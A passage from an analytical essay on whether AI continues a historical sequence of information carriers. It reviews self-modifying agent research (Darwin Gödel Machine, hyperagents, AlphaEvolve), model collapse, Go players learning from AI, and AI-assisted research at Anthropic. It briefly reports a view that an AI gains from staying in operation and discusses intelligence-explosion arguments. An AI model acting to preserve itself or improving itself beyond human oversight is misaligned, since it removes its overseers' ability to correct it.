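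The comparison can't separate the effect of population from that of information carriers either. The Old World had writing and printing, the Americas had writing, and Australia and Tasmania had neither, so a theory based on carriers predicts the same order. The two explanations may also work together. Kremer assumes that an idea can eventually reach everyone in a region, and a better medium is one way it can spread.

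Energy, which Adams put at the centre of his theory, is a weaker rival explanation. In his data, power from coal grew at a roughly constant 7 percent a year, so on its own it would explain exponential growth but not a rising growth rate. Energy also can't easily explain why American towns that accepted Carnegie libraries patented more than towns that turned them down, since both could buy the same coal. It could still set the overall pace of change. Testing that would require comparing societies with similar media but very different supplies of fuel.

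### Will a new paradigm always arrive?

Other critics accept that change has accelerated but expect it to level off. The physicist Theodore Modis argued in the early 2000s that the acceleration was the first half of an S-curve and that the rate of change was already near its peak. *Exponential AI takeoff is a myth* makes a similar case, pointing out that growth in world population and in the number of scientific papers has begun to slow.

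You can rarely tell from past data whether growth is exponential or follows an S-curve, because an S-curve looks exponential at first. At 1 percent of its ceiling, an S-curve lies 1 percent below the exponential it started out following. At 10 percent, it lies 10 percent below, which is still too little to notice in noisy data. Modis could therefore be right about a ceiling that no one can yet see, but it is hard for him to show that it exists or where it is.

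The record of individual technologies gives Kurzweil some support. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* notes that S-curves can describe short stretches of progress but don't hold up over longer periods. For example, the method of printing circuits onto chips with light seemed to be levelling off but later kept improving.

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves suggested that a "complexity brake" could slow progress, because the brain gets harder to understand as scientists learn more about it (quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress*, 2011). They thought Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2045 would require a huge acceleration in brain science. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three routes they considered: understanding the brain in detail, copying it, or building something equivalent from scratch.

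The brake is plausible for neuroscience and resembles the falling research productivity that economists have measured, but it turned out to be a poor guide to AI. Engineers have since built very capable systems by training neural networks on large amounts of data, without first understanding the brain in detail.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and ignored the arguments in his book. His main reply, which *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reposts, was that they had confused the limits of one paradigm, such as vacuum tubes, with the limits of the whole trend. He also compared his law with thermodynamics, in which a gas's behaviour is predictable even though each molecule's path is not.

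The comparison with a gas is weak. Thermodynamics is reliable because even a small amount of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, and their irregularities average out. By Kurzweil's count, computing had gone through four changes of paradigm. Four successes are some reason to expect a fifth, but they are too few for irregularities to average out, so they don't establish a law.

The reply may also be impossible to refute, because Kurzweil can attribute a slowdown to the end of an old paradigm and a speedup to the start of a new one. To make it testable, he would have to choose a measure in advance and state how long a slowdown must last to count as a failure.

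In 2001 Kurzweil came close to doing this. He predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 and that three-dimensional circuits would take over. Price-performance has so far kept growing exponentially, as he predicted, but the handover to three-dimensional circuits is at best partial. Chipmakers now stack memory in layers, while the chips that do the calculating remain largely flat. Fisher and Severini describe Kurzweil's successive S-curves as each steeper than the last, but price-performance has recently improved more slowly than in the 1990s, when he found that computing power per dollar was doubling about every year.

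Outside computing, some technologies never got a lasting successor. Jets replaced propellers on long routes, but airlines retired the supersonic Concorde in 2003, and passengers today fly no faster than they did in the 1960s. This counts against the 2001 version of the law, which applied to all technology, but not against the version in Kurzweil's 2024 book, which is only that information technologies get exponentially cheaper. The narrower law is easier to defend and to test, but a trend in the price of computing can't explain why brains, language or writing appeared when they did.

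## Can machines learn to improve how they learn?

Cheaper computing lets people search for longer, but it doesn't improve the search method. It is hard to tell whether search has improved in living things, because nobody can rerun the history of life with one mechanism removed. Researchers can run that test on computer programs, including some that rewrite their own code.

Meta-learning improves the learning procedure itself, using two loops. In the inner loop, a program learns a task, such as playing a video game. In the outer loop, another procedure changes how the program learns and keeps the changes that lead to better results. Hinton and Nowlan's simulation had the same structure, since its organisms learned during their lives while selection changed the genes they started with.

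| Meta-learning | Biological counterpart |
|---|---|
| Inner loop: a program learns a task | An animal learns during its life |
| What the program has learned | Memories and skills, which die with the animal |
| Outer loop: a procedure changes the learner | Natural selection changes genes over generations |
| Learning rule and network structure | Inherited brain structure, including what feels good or bad |
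| Training tasks | The environment |
| Score after training | Number of offspring |

Let φ be the learning rule and w what the program knows. Each step of the inner loop replaces w with

w′ = U_φ(w, experience),

where U_φ is the update that the rule prescribes. After a fixed number of steps the program takes a test, and the outer loop looks for the φ that leads to the highest score. Suppose that under the original rule, each attempt at a task removes 10 percent of the remaining error. The program then needs 22 attempts to cut its error to a tenth. If the outer loop finds a rule that removes 37 percent, five attempts are enough.

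When an outer loop finds a better learning rule for a program, the program learns faster from then on, but the outer loop gets no better at finding the next rule. A second loop could improve the outer loop, but then nothing would improve the second loop, and adding more loops only repeats the problem. A self-referential program avoids this because it can rewrite the part of itself that does the rewriting.

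### From a thesis to a research programme

The German computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber explored self-reference in his university thesis, *Evolutionary principles in self-referential learning, or on learning how to learn* (Schmidhuber, 1987), whose subtitle, "The meta-meta-... hook", alluded to the endless levels. He recalls in *Metalearning Machines Learn to Learn (1987-)* (Schmidhuber, 2020) that he drew a robot bootstrapping itself on the cover. In 2003 he described the Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the change will help. Such proofs are out of reach for most real changes. For example, a new testing tool might help a program in one setting and hinder it in another, and only a trial can show which.

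In *Evolvability Search*, Mengistu, Lehman and Clune (2016) gave artificial evolution the foresight that natural selection lacks. They evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through a maze. To score a network, they made 200 mutated offspring, counted how many clearly different places the offspring reached, and then discarded the offspring. The networks with the highest counts reproduced. The score measures evolvability in Kirschner and Gerhart's broad sense, which includes variation that isn't useful.

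The maze was deceptive because moving closer to the goal often led into a dead end. Selecting robots for getting closer to the goal solved the maze in only 3 of 50 runs, while selecting for evolvability solved it in 49. Novelty search, which rewards robots for ending up somewhere new, solved it in all 50 and also produced better walkers in a second task with a two-legged robot.

The advantage of evolvability search appeared when the researchers moved the most evolvable networks to a much larger maze without evolving them further. The offspring of networks from evolvability search explored more of the maze than those from the other two methods. Evolvability selected in one environment therefore carried over to an unfamiliar one, which the bacterial experiments had not clearly shown.

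But evolvability search took a lot of computing, because every network needed 200 extra trials. Mengistu and colleagues ran the other methods for up to 5,000 generations, and evolvability leveled off well below what evolvability search achieved. Even those longer runs used far less computing, so the advantage of evolvability search may come partly from the extra computing rather than from a better method.

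Clune (2019), in *AI-GAs*, proposed automating the whole design of AI. An AI-generating algorithm would search for three things, which he called pillars: network architectures, learning algorithms, and training environments. He argued that learned solutions tend to replace hand-designed ones. In computer vision, for example, programmers first wrote the rules, then designed features such as edge detectors for a program to combine, and from about 2012 trained whole systems on data.

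Clune also argued that the approach has already worked once, because evolution produced the human mind from very simple beginnings. This shows that such a search can succeed, but not that anyone has enough computing power to run one. Clune acknowledged that natural evolution used "unfathomable amounts of computation". He expected environments to be the hardest of the three areas, and *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review, still describes research on environments as very sparse.

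### A learning rule that nobody wrote

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by rewarding it for good results. Its learning rule determines how each experience changes the agent's network. Researchers have usually designed these rules by hand, through long trial and error. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues instead used an outer loop to find a learning rule.

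A second neural network, the meta-network, replaced the hand-written rule. At first it gave random instructions. A large population of agents used it to learn, each in its own environment. The outer loop then estimated how small changes to the meta-network would affect the agents' performance, and adjusted the meta-network to improve it. After many rounds, the meta-network had become an effective learning rule.

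The researchers found one version of the rule using 57 Atari video games, then tested it on two other collections of games. It performed well there too, although the agents saw very different things and could take very different actions. Adding those collections to the training set produced a second version, which they tested on more unfamiliar games. The rule improved as they increased the number and variety of environments. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, a forerunner from 2020, had already found a rule in toy environments that also worked on Atari games.

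So the gain transfers to new tasks, and richer environments increase it, as Clune's proposal would predict. But a better rule doesn't speed up the search for the next one, because the discovered rule trains agents to play games, while a different method, chosen by people, improves the rule. The search also moves in small steps through the rules that the meta-network can express, so a very different idea of how to learn would probably require people to redesign the meta-network.

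### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. Their system improves coding agents, each consisting of a language model and the surrounding code that gives it tools and instructions. Only the surrounding code, often called scaffolding, can change. The model stays the same throughout. The system works as follows:

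1. An archive starts with one simple agent that can run commands and edit files.
2. The system picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring agents with high scores and few offspring.
3. The parent examines the records of its own test, proposes a new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
4. The new agent attempts 10 programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it gets a longer test, and the best agents get the longest.
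5. Every new agent that runs and can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scored below its parent.

The preference for few offspring keeps one successful agent from taking over. For illustration, suppose an agent's chance of selection is proportional to its score divided by one plus its number of offspring. An agent that scores 30 percent and has no offspring is then more than twice as likely to be chosen as one that scores 50 percent and has three. Unlike natural selection, the system makes deliberate changes, since each parent looks for the causes of its own failures.

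After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 percent of tasks on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, compared with 20 percent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14 to 38 percent on a sample of 50 tasks, and from 14.2 to 30.7 percent on the full test. The gain was smaller on the full test, probably because an agent that scores highest among many on a small sample owes part of its score to luck.

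The agents invented useful but ordinary techniques. They learned to view part of a file instead of all of it, to replace a few words without rewriting everything, and to make several attempts and have a model choose the best. These techniques also helped on tests that had not been used to select the agents. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9 percent on Polyglot, twice the first agent's score. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5 percent on SWE-bench, compared with 20 percent for the first agent, a smaller gain that could easily be chance on a test of a few hundred tasks.

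Zhang and colleagues also ran the system with parts removed. In one version, the first agent made all the modifications, so its descendants never used their better tools on themselves. Scores rose early, but the gains soon tapered off. Another version had no archive and always modified the latest working agent, so one bad change made later improvements harder. In the full SWE-bench run, two ancestors of the best agent scored lower than their parents, at rounds 4 and 56. A system that accepted only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

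The run with a fixed modifier is the best evidence here that the gain compounds, because it suggests later agents were better than the first at finding improvements. But it doesn't show that the gains grew from round to round. Zhang and colleagues also do not establish whether a longer run would keep improving. One SWE-bench run took about two weeks, or roughly four hours per new agent.

The system relies on the assumption that agents that do better on coding tests are also better at rewriting themselves. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which tries to measure this ability to self-improve more directly. It guides its search by the success of an agent's whole clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. This makes lineage selection an explicit rule, and it resembles evolvability search, except that it looks for coding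 ability instead of variety.

### AlphaEvolve and its own training

AlphaEvolve evolves programs that solve a particular problem. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes AlphaEvolve's loop as an imitation of natural selection. A language model modifies some of the better programs in a population, and an automatic evaluator, usually supplied by the user, scores the results. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) says that a fast Gemini model proposes many ideas, while a more powerful one contributes fewer but better suggestions.

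In one case AlphaEvolve improved parts of an optimisation procedure through 15 successive changes, and the procedure then found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The previous best method in this setting, based on a 1969 algorithm by Volker Strassen, needed 49. AlphaEvolve also worked on more than 50 open mathematical problems. It matched the best known solution in about 75 percent of them and beat it in 20 percent.

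Some of AlphaEvolve's improvements help train the models that power it. It made one kernel, a small and heavily used piece of code, 23 percent faster, which reduced Gemini's training time by 1 percent. This is a feedback loop, but a weak one. The faster kernel takes about 19 percent less time to run. If that saves 1 percent of all training time, the kernel originally accounted for only about 5 percent. Reducing its running time to zero would save no more than that, so larger gains have to come from other parts of training. If each new generation of models cut training time by another 1 percent, halving it would take 69 generations.

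A better way of scheduling jobs in Google's data centres recovers another 0.7 percent of the company's computing power. This is a one-time gain in capacity, because the share recovered stays the same from day to day. The saving in engineers' time may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that improving a kernel now takes days of automated experiments instead of weeks of expert work. How much this speeds up development of the next model depends on how much of the remaining work still needs people. Google Cloud's later figures for the kernel and the data centres are the same ones, so they aren't evidence of a second round of savings.

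People also do part of the outer loop's work by deciding what counts as a good solution. A program can score well while violating a requirement that nobody thought to write down. Google DeepMind could set up most of the mathematical problems in hours, but *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) found that experts spent many months discovering the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

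### Rewriting the rewriter

The Darwin Gödel Machine uses a fixed procedure to choose what each parent works on. Some older systems made parts of such procedures editable. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026) gives two examples from 2023: STOP, a program that improves code, including its own, and Promptbreeder, which evolves task instructions along with the instructions for changing them.

*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extends the Darwin Gödel Machine. A hyperagent is a single program that can edit itself. One part does the task, and another, which I will call the improver, makes improvements. Because the hyperagent can edit the improver too, it can in principle get better at improving itself even when the task has nothing to do with coding.

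On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4 to 26.7 percent, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine, so an editable improver brought no clear advantage in coding. The other tests were predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, and designing rewards that train a simulated four-legged robot:

| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First hyperagent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
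| Improver kept fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The scores of zero exaggerate the gain. The first hyperagent scored zero on papers because its answers were in the wrong format, whereas tossing a coin would have scored about 0.5. Much of the early progress was therefore learning to format answers correctly. The system with a fixed improver usually failed to learn this in 100 rounds, but it might have done much better with a slightly better starting program. The hand-adapted system is a fairer comparison. Hyperagents scored higher than it on both tasks, but not by a statistically significant margin, so they roughly matched an improvement procedure that people had tailored to the tasks.

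Zhang and colleagues then tested whether the improver had learned anything general. They took hyperagents that had evolved on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematical problems. They kept the improver fixed for 50 rounds and measured how far the best new agent surpassed the starting one:

| Parts carried over from earlier runs | Gain in grading accuracy |
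|---|---|
| Neither | 0.00 |
| Task-solving part only | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the improver, which had added a record of past scores and a memory for lessons from earlier rounds. One note recorded that accuracy on papers had fallen from 61 to 52 percent because the last change had overcorrected, and the next version adjusted in the opposite direction. Improvers from the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine produced no gain on the grading task. This is good evidence that a program can get better at improving programs and carry that skill to a new field, although the starting score was again zero because of the answer format.

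The evidence for compounding is much weaker. In a longer test, hyperagents could keep rewriting their improvers for 200 rounds. Those with experience from earlier tasks reached 0.64, and those starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that chance could explain. The experienced hyperagents were ahead at first, but the others almost caught up. If better improvers kept producing still better ones, the gap should have widened.

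Progress also seems to have levelled off. The experienced hyperagents had already reached 0.63 after 50 rounds with a fixed improver, so four times as many rounds and the freedom to rewrite the improver added almost nothing. The task still allowed higher scores. When the system started from a human-designed grader that scored 0.67, it raised the score to 0.70. Zhang and colleagues state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

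A stronger test would give the first, second and third improvers in a chain the same starting agent and the same budget, and check whether each improved the agent more than the previous improver did. The grading experiment compares only two versions. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) applies the same principle to robots, comparing old and new improvement methods by the updates they produce on equal budgets. Robots also need physical experiments, which take time however good the improver is, a limit that software mostly avoids.

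### A better loop or a better model?

All these self-editing agents depend on a language model that people trained separately, so an agent can also improve because someone gives it a stronger model. In the Darwin Gödel Machine experiments, Zhang and colleagues put different models into the first and the best agent, which allows a comparison on SWE-bench:

| Model | First agent | Evolved agent |
|---|---|---|
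| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used during the run | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |

The evolved scaffolding helped all three models, not only the one it evolved with, but the gain ranged from 10 to 40.5 percentage points. The newer Claude model did no better than the older one in the first agent, but did 9.5 points better in the evolved agent. How much of the improvement is credited to the scaffolding and how much to the new model therefore depends on which is added first. Starting from 20 percent, adding the scaffolding first gains 30 points, and the new model then adds 9.5. If the new model is added first, it appears to lose a point, and the scaffolding then adds 40.5.

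*CodeEvolve* (2025) offers evidence that the design of the loop matters by itself. This open-source system, which can run on freely downloadable models, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on 5 of 9 benchmarks. That comparison is loose because the two systems may have used different amounts of computing. With matched settings and budgets, CodeEvolve outperformed two other open-source systems on 6 of 9 problems.

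Agents that change only their scaffolding can't get past the limits of their model. Letting them train their own successors would make the loop more complete, but Zhang and colleagues left this for future work because of the cost. Each round would last as long as a training run, and the result would depend heavily on how much computing power the agents received.

The tests also limit hyperagents, which cannot change their tasks, the scoring or, in the main experiments, how the system chooses parents. Once an agent does nearly everything a test rewards, its score can no longer guide improvement. *SelfSearch* (2026) removes the reward and has agents modify themselves using records of their earlier modifications, but its searches last only ten generations, too few to reveal a long-term trend. Living things have never had a fixed test, because each species is part of other species' environment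 and changes it by evolving. The nearest equivalent for machines would be a system that invents harder tasks as its agents improve, the least developed part of Clune's proposal.

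## Is AI the next carrier in the sequence?

An AI model is a file of numbers in digital memory, so it isn't a new way to store or copy information, but it does change how information is used. A book has no effect until somebody reads it, and until recently the same was true of most digital text. An AI model can take in human writing and produce new text, programs and proofs, so digital information can now give rise to useful variants without passing through a human brain.

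Earlier carriers passed results on reliably, and some helped people build the next carrier. Researchers disagree about whether AI does the same.

### Three views

Gillings and colleagues regard digital information as a new replicator, and AI as one expression of it, as a body is an expression of DNA. They argue that digital information may vary enough to evolve even though copying is nearly perfect. Computers copy far faster than cells do, which may make up for the rarity of errors, and software can combine material from an enormous number of files.

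They expect digital and biological information to become more closely integrated and either merge or compete. A merger would create a larger unit with a division of labour, as happened when simpler cells combined into the eukaryotic cell. Early signs of this include cochlear implants and online dating, in which algorithms influence who has children with whom. An AI system would not need to be conscious to compete, since staying in operation helps it to finish almost any task.

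The comparison with living things is weakest on reproduction. Gillings and colleagues concede that digital systems can't reproduce without a supply of energy and instructions, but say the same is true of a starved animal. But an animal normally finds its own food, while computers rely on people to build and power them. Their examples of people merging with computers show that people depend on computers, but don't yet show that natural selection acts on the two as a unit.

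*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) places AI in the same series as writing and print. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, defines a cultural technology as one that changes how ideas get from mind to mind. A large model does this by summarising what millions of people have written and letting others rework it. Farrell and colleagues compare this to a market price, which sums up what many buyers and sellers know without anyone learning the details. Both summaries lose information. Models are most accurate about whatever is common in their training data, so they could make culture more uniform.

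In this view, people still have to supply the new ideas, because they observe the world, revise their beliefs and set new goals. "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation," Farrell and colleagues write. Farrell and Shalizi develop the argument in *AI as social technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They describe AI as another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution" that also produced modern markets and bureaucracies, and they think its effects will depend on how it conflicts with existing institutions. If they are right, AI could speed up discovery as print may have done, but human inventiveness would still limit the pace.

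In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argues that AI would break the pattern. He imagines a graph of the rate at which complex order arises on Earth, with only two sudden jumps, one when natural selection began and one when human minds began to design things. A mutation that improves fitness by 3 percent takes about 768 generations to spread through a sexual population of 100,000, or about 15,000 years for humans, while a programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

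Everything since the second jump, including farming, science and computers, came from brains of essentially the same design. People could use the gains to build more schools and better tools, but not larger or faster brains. An AI system could use its gains to add processors and improve the algorithms it thinks with. Yudkowsky therefore expects a self-improving AI either to get stuck without outside help or to improve very rapidly, with only a narrow range in between.

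Yudkowsky once asked Kurzweil why the same curve for computing power should continue after machines had a billion times the power of a human brain. Kurzweil replied that those machines would keep the curve going. Yudkowsky objected that the curve describes how fast human engineers solve problems, so much faster engineers should push progress above it. The economist Robin Hanson preferred to extrapolate from earlier jumps in growth. He counted animal brains, humans, farming and industry, and concluded that after the next jump the economy's doubling time might fall to between a week and a month. Yudkowsky answered that everyone who argues this way picks a different set of precedents and gets a different answer.

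Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil is sound, but his own graph, like Kurzweil's "order", lacks a unit. He also understates the importance of earlier carriers. Culture has improved the search process without redesigning the brain. Someone who has learned statistics and has access to a laboratory searches for answers more effectively than someone with an identical brain and neither advantage.

### When models learn from models

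If AI-written text fills the internet, later models will learn partly from the output of earlier ones. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* that this can lead to what they call model collapse. Rare content disappears first. Later the output loses most of its variety and bears little resemblance to the original data.

This can happen even if every model learns perfectly. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain rare bird, and a model reproduces this frequency exactly. If it writes 1,000 documents to train its successor, there is a 37 percent chance that none mentions the bird. The successor then has no information about the bird to pass on. Small animal populations lose rare genes in the same way, a process biologists call genetic drift.

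Shumailov and colleagues tested the effect on a small language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and so on. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better. When they kept none of the original text, perplexity rose from 20 to 28, still far below the 115 the model scored before it was trained on any of the articles. When each generation also received a random tenth of the original data, performance declined only slightly.

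Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that new text usually joins old text instead of replacing it. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. When each model's output replaced the previous data, the error kept rising. When they added the output to the existing data, the error stayed the same or fell. They also analysed a simple linear model mathematically. If the first model's error is 1, later errors are roughly these:

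| Generation | Generated data replace the real data | The same, but with a larger dataset each time | Generated data join the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 1.6 |

Generation i adds an error of 1 in the first case, 1/i in the second and at most 1/i² in the third. The total error is bounded only in the third case, where it stays below about 1.64. Keeping the originals therefore matters more than producing more text. But in an experiment with pictures of faces, models trained on accumulated data still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses.

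New human writing helps too, even if nobody can tell it apart from machine writing. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, studied a learner that estimates the average and spread of a bell-shaped distribution from an unlabelled mixture of real and generated data. The learner eventually reaches the right answer if a fixed share of the data is real, however small that share is. But learning slows down once more than half of each new batch is generated. Above that level, their equations imply that the squared error shrinks in proportion to N^(−2(1 − α)), where α is the generated share and N is the amount of data. When α is 90 percent, halving the squared error takes 32 times as much data, compared with twice as much when all the data is real.

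Language models are far more complicated than a bell curve, and the theory of model collapse is not settled. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) lists theoretical results showing that mixing in real data reduces collapse for six classes of learning method, while *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persists despite mixing. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* even predicts that generations of learners can settle on a well-structured language by learning from one another's output.

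The models in the basic collapse experiments pass on whatever they generate, good or bad, so there is copying without selection. Recent Go programs learned by playing against themselves, without any human games, and became far stronger than any person. This worked because the rules of Go determine who wins each game. Machine output can therefore be excellent training material if a reliable test separates the good from the bad. This weakens the argument that people have to supply all the innovation, at least in fields that have such a test.

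### Do people learn from machines?

AlphaGo, a program from Google DeepMind, defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, and strong programs became freely available the following year. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021, using a superhuman program to estimate how much worse each move was than the program's own choice. The quality of human play changed little in the 66 years before AlphaGo and rose quickly afterwards.

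Players also began to try new moves earlier in the game. The researchers defined a game's new move as the first one that made its sequence different from every earlier game in their data. The quality of these moves improved by 1.11 points on the study's index, compared with 0.60 for other moves, so new moves went from scoring 0.61 points below the others to 0.09 below.

Memorising the programs' moves can't explain all of this. About 60 percent of human moves differed from the program's choice, and those improved too. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, although by move 21 nearly every game has reached a position the players have never seen.

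*Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment that makes it likely that AI caused the improvement, which the timing alone doesn't prove. Go players serving in the South Korean army had no access to the programs and did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The article also summarises a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of play rose by about two percentage points and levelled off in less than two years. That looks like a level effect, in which players learned what the programs could teach them and then went back to improving slowly.

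Beheim (2025), in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, found an even smaller cultural change. In 118,348 games played since 1600, AI caused only a modest, brief disruption in the opening moves. Beheim looked at the first two moves and Shin and colleagues at the first 60, so the two results are compatible. Openings have recently become less varied, but this happened as many small groups of players gave way to a few large ones, so AI may not be responsible.

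Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, tested whether a machine's discovery can outlast the machine. Their 1,155 participants earned points by choosing a path through a network of rewards and penalties. The best strategy was to accept losses early on to reach much larger rewards later, which people tend to avoid. The experiment worked like this:

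1. Each of 30 populations had five generations of eight players. In half of them, three players in the first generation were programs that had practised on 1,000 networks. Human players in that generation had practised on six.
2. Players in later generations saw the scores of five players from the previous generation, chose one to learn from, and watched that player's moves.
3. They then recorded their own moves on new networks for the next generation.

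Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the best strategy. In the mixed populations, people learned it from the programs, and in 9 of these 15 populations it survived to the last generation, long after the programs had gone. Between 30 and 50 percent of players in the mixed populations could explain the strategy in words.

Brinkmann and colleagues conclude that a machine can change human culture if its discovery is hard for people to make, easy for them to learn and visibly better than what they already do. They designed the task to meet all three conditions, but many real discoveries don't. The program AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins far better than people can, but Brinkmann and colleagues note that it has not yet given biologists new intuitions about how proteins fold. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*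 uses the term machine-unique knowledge for information that a machine holds and people lack, and describes a way to search for the parts of it that people can learn.

### A proof that few people understand

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed, was perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

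Mathematicians needed only about a day to establish that the proof was correct. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proves the right statement, and several separate programs checked the logic. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) reports that his own checks of all 175,187 files found no errors.

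Understanding the proof takes longer. Rubinstein wrote a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems. Its second draft, from 22 November, was 265 pages and still relied on 13 statements that it did not prove. Three days later, a 76,000-line version of the computer proof appeared. It is more than 200 times shorter than the original, which may make the ideas easier to extract. For now, computers can store, copy and verify a major discovery that hardly anyone has learned. No earlier carrier allowed that, because a written proof was useless until somebody understood it.

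The result is hard to reconcile with what Farrell and colleagues judged in 2025, that AI was still very far from human abilities to find out what is true. They could reply that the proof builds on many published theorems and on Mathlib, a library of mathematics that people assembled. But Ogburn described nearly all inventions as combinations of earlier ones, so building on earlier work doesn't distinguish Claude from a human mathematician.

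Mathematics is also unusually well suited to AI. A proof checker can quickly establish whether a proof is valid, and a machine can try an enormous number of approaches without harming anyone. Finding out whether a drug is safe or a school reform works takes much longer, however quickly AI proposes them. Success in mathematics is therefore good evidence that AI can speed up discovery where tests are fast and reliable, but weaker evidence that it can do so in other fields.

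### Is AI building its own successor?

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 percent in February. This is the most direct evidence that AI helps build the next AI. The estimate comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work.

The share of the work that Claude does is also different from the gain in research speed. If the tasks it does used to take 26 percent of researchers' time and now take none, and the other tasks take as long as before, the whole job takes 74 percent of the original time, so research goes about 35 percent faster. At a share of 90 percent, it could go up to ten times as fast. These are upper limits for a fixed list of tasks, though Claude may also do useful work that nobody would otherwise have had time for. The share's rapid rise since February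 can't continue for long, because quadrupling again would take it past 100 percent. Whether the remaining gains would keep AI research accelerating depends on the feedback exponent, which is still uncertain.

A better AI model is also not a new information carrier, because it is still stored in digital memory, just as a better printed textbook is still print. Claude's work on its successors is evidence of feedback within one carrier. To lead to the next carrier, AI would have to help create a different way of storing and passing on information, and so far it has not.

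One could instead count AI itself as the new carrier, because it changes how information is used. The interval would then fit the theory well, since about 500 years passed between the printing press and programmable computers, and only about 80 between those computers and capable language models. But this adds only one interval to a short list, and it requires widening the definition of a carrier to include AI.

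### Faster discovery, slower change

The US economy does not yet show a comparable speed-up. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate was at the low end of the range for the previous two years, and at that rate output per hour would take 33 years to double.

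This figure is a poor measure of discovery, since proving the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to it. We also can't tell from it how fast productivity would have grown without AI. But it does show that dramatic progress in one field can coincide with ordinary growth in the whole economy.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on changes in people and organisations than on those improvements. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. Their argument about pace fits the history of earlier carriers. Babylonians kept accounts for many centuries before they used writing for systematic astronomy, and China printed books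 for centuries without a lasting acceleration in its economy.

The argument applies least to AI companies themselves. They can start using a new model as soon as it is ready, and much of their work is code they can test quickly, whereas a hospital may need trials, training and approval first. If AI produces a lasting acceleration, it should therefore appear in AI research well before it appears in national statistics. Kapoor and colleagues take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will end in superintelligence. Slow productivity growth in 2026 is consistent with both their view and Yudkowsky's, because the breakthrough he describes would begin only once an AI system could keep improving itself without outside help.
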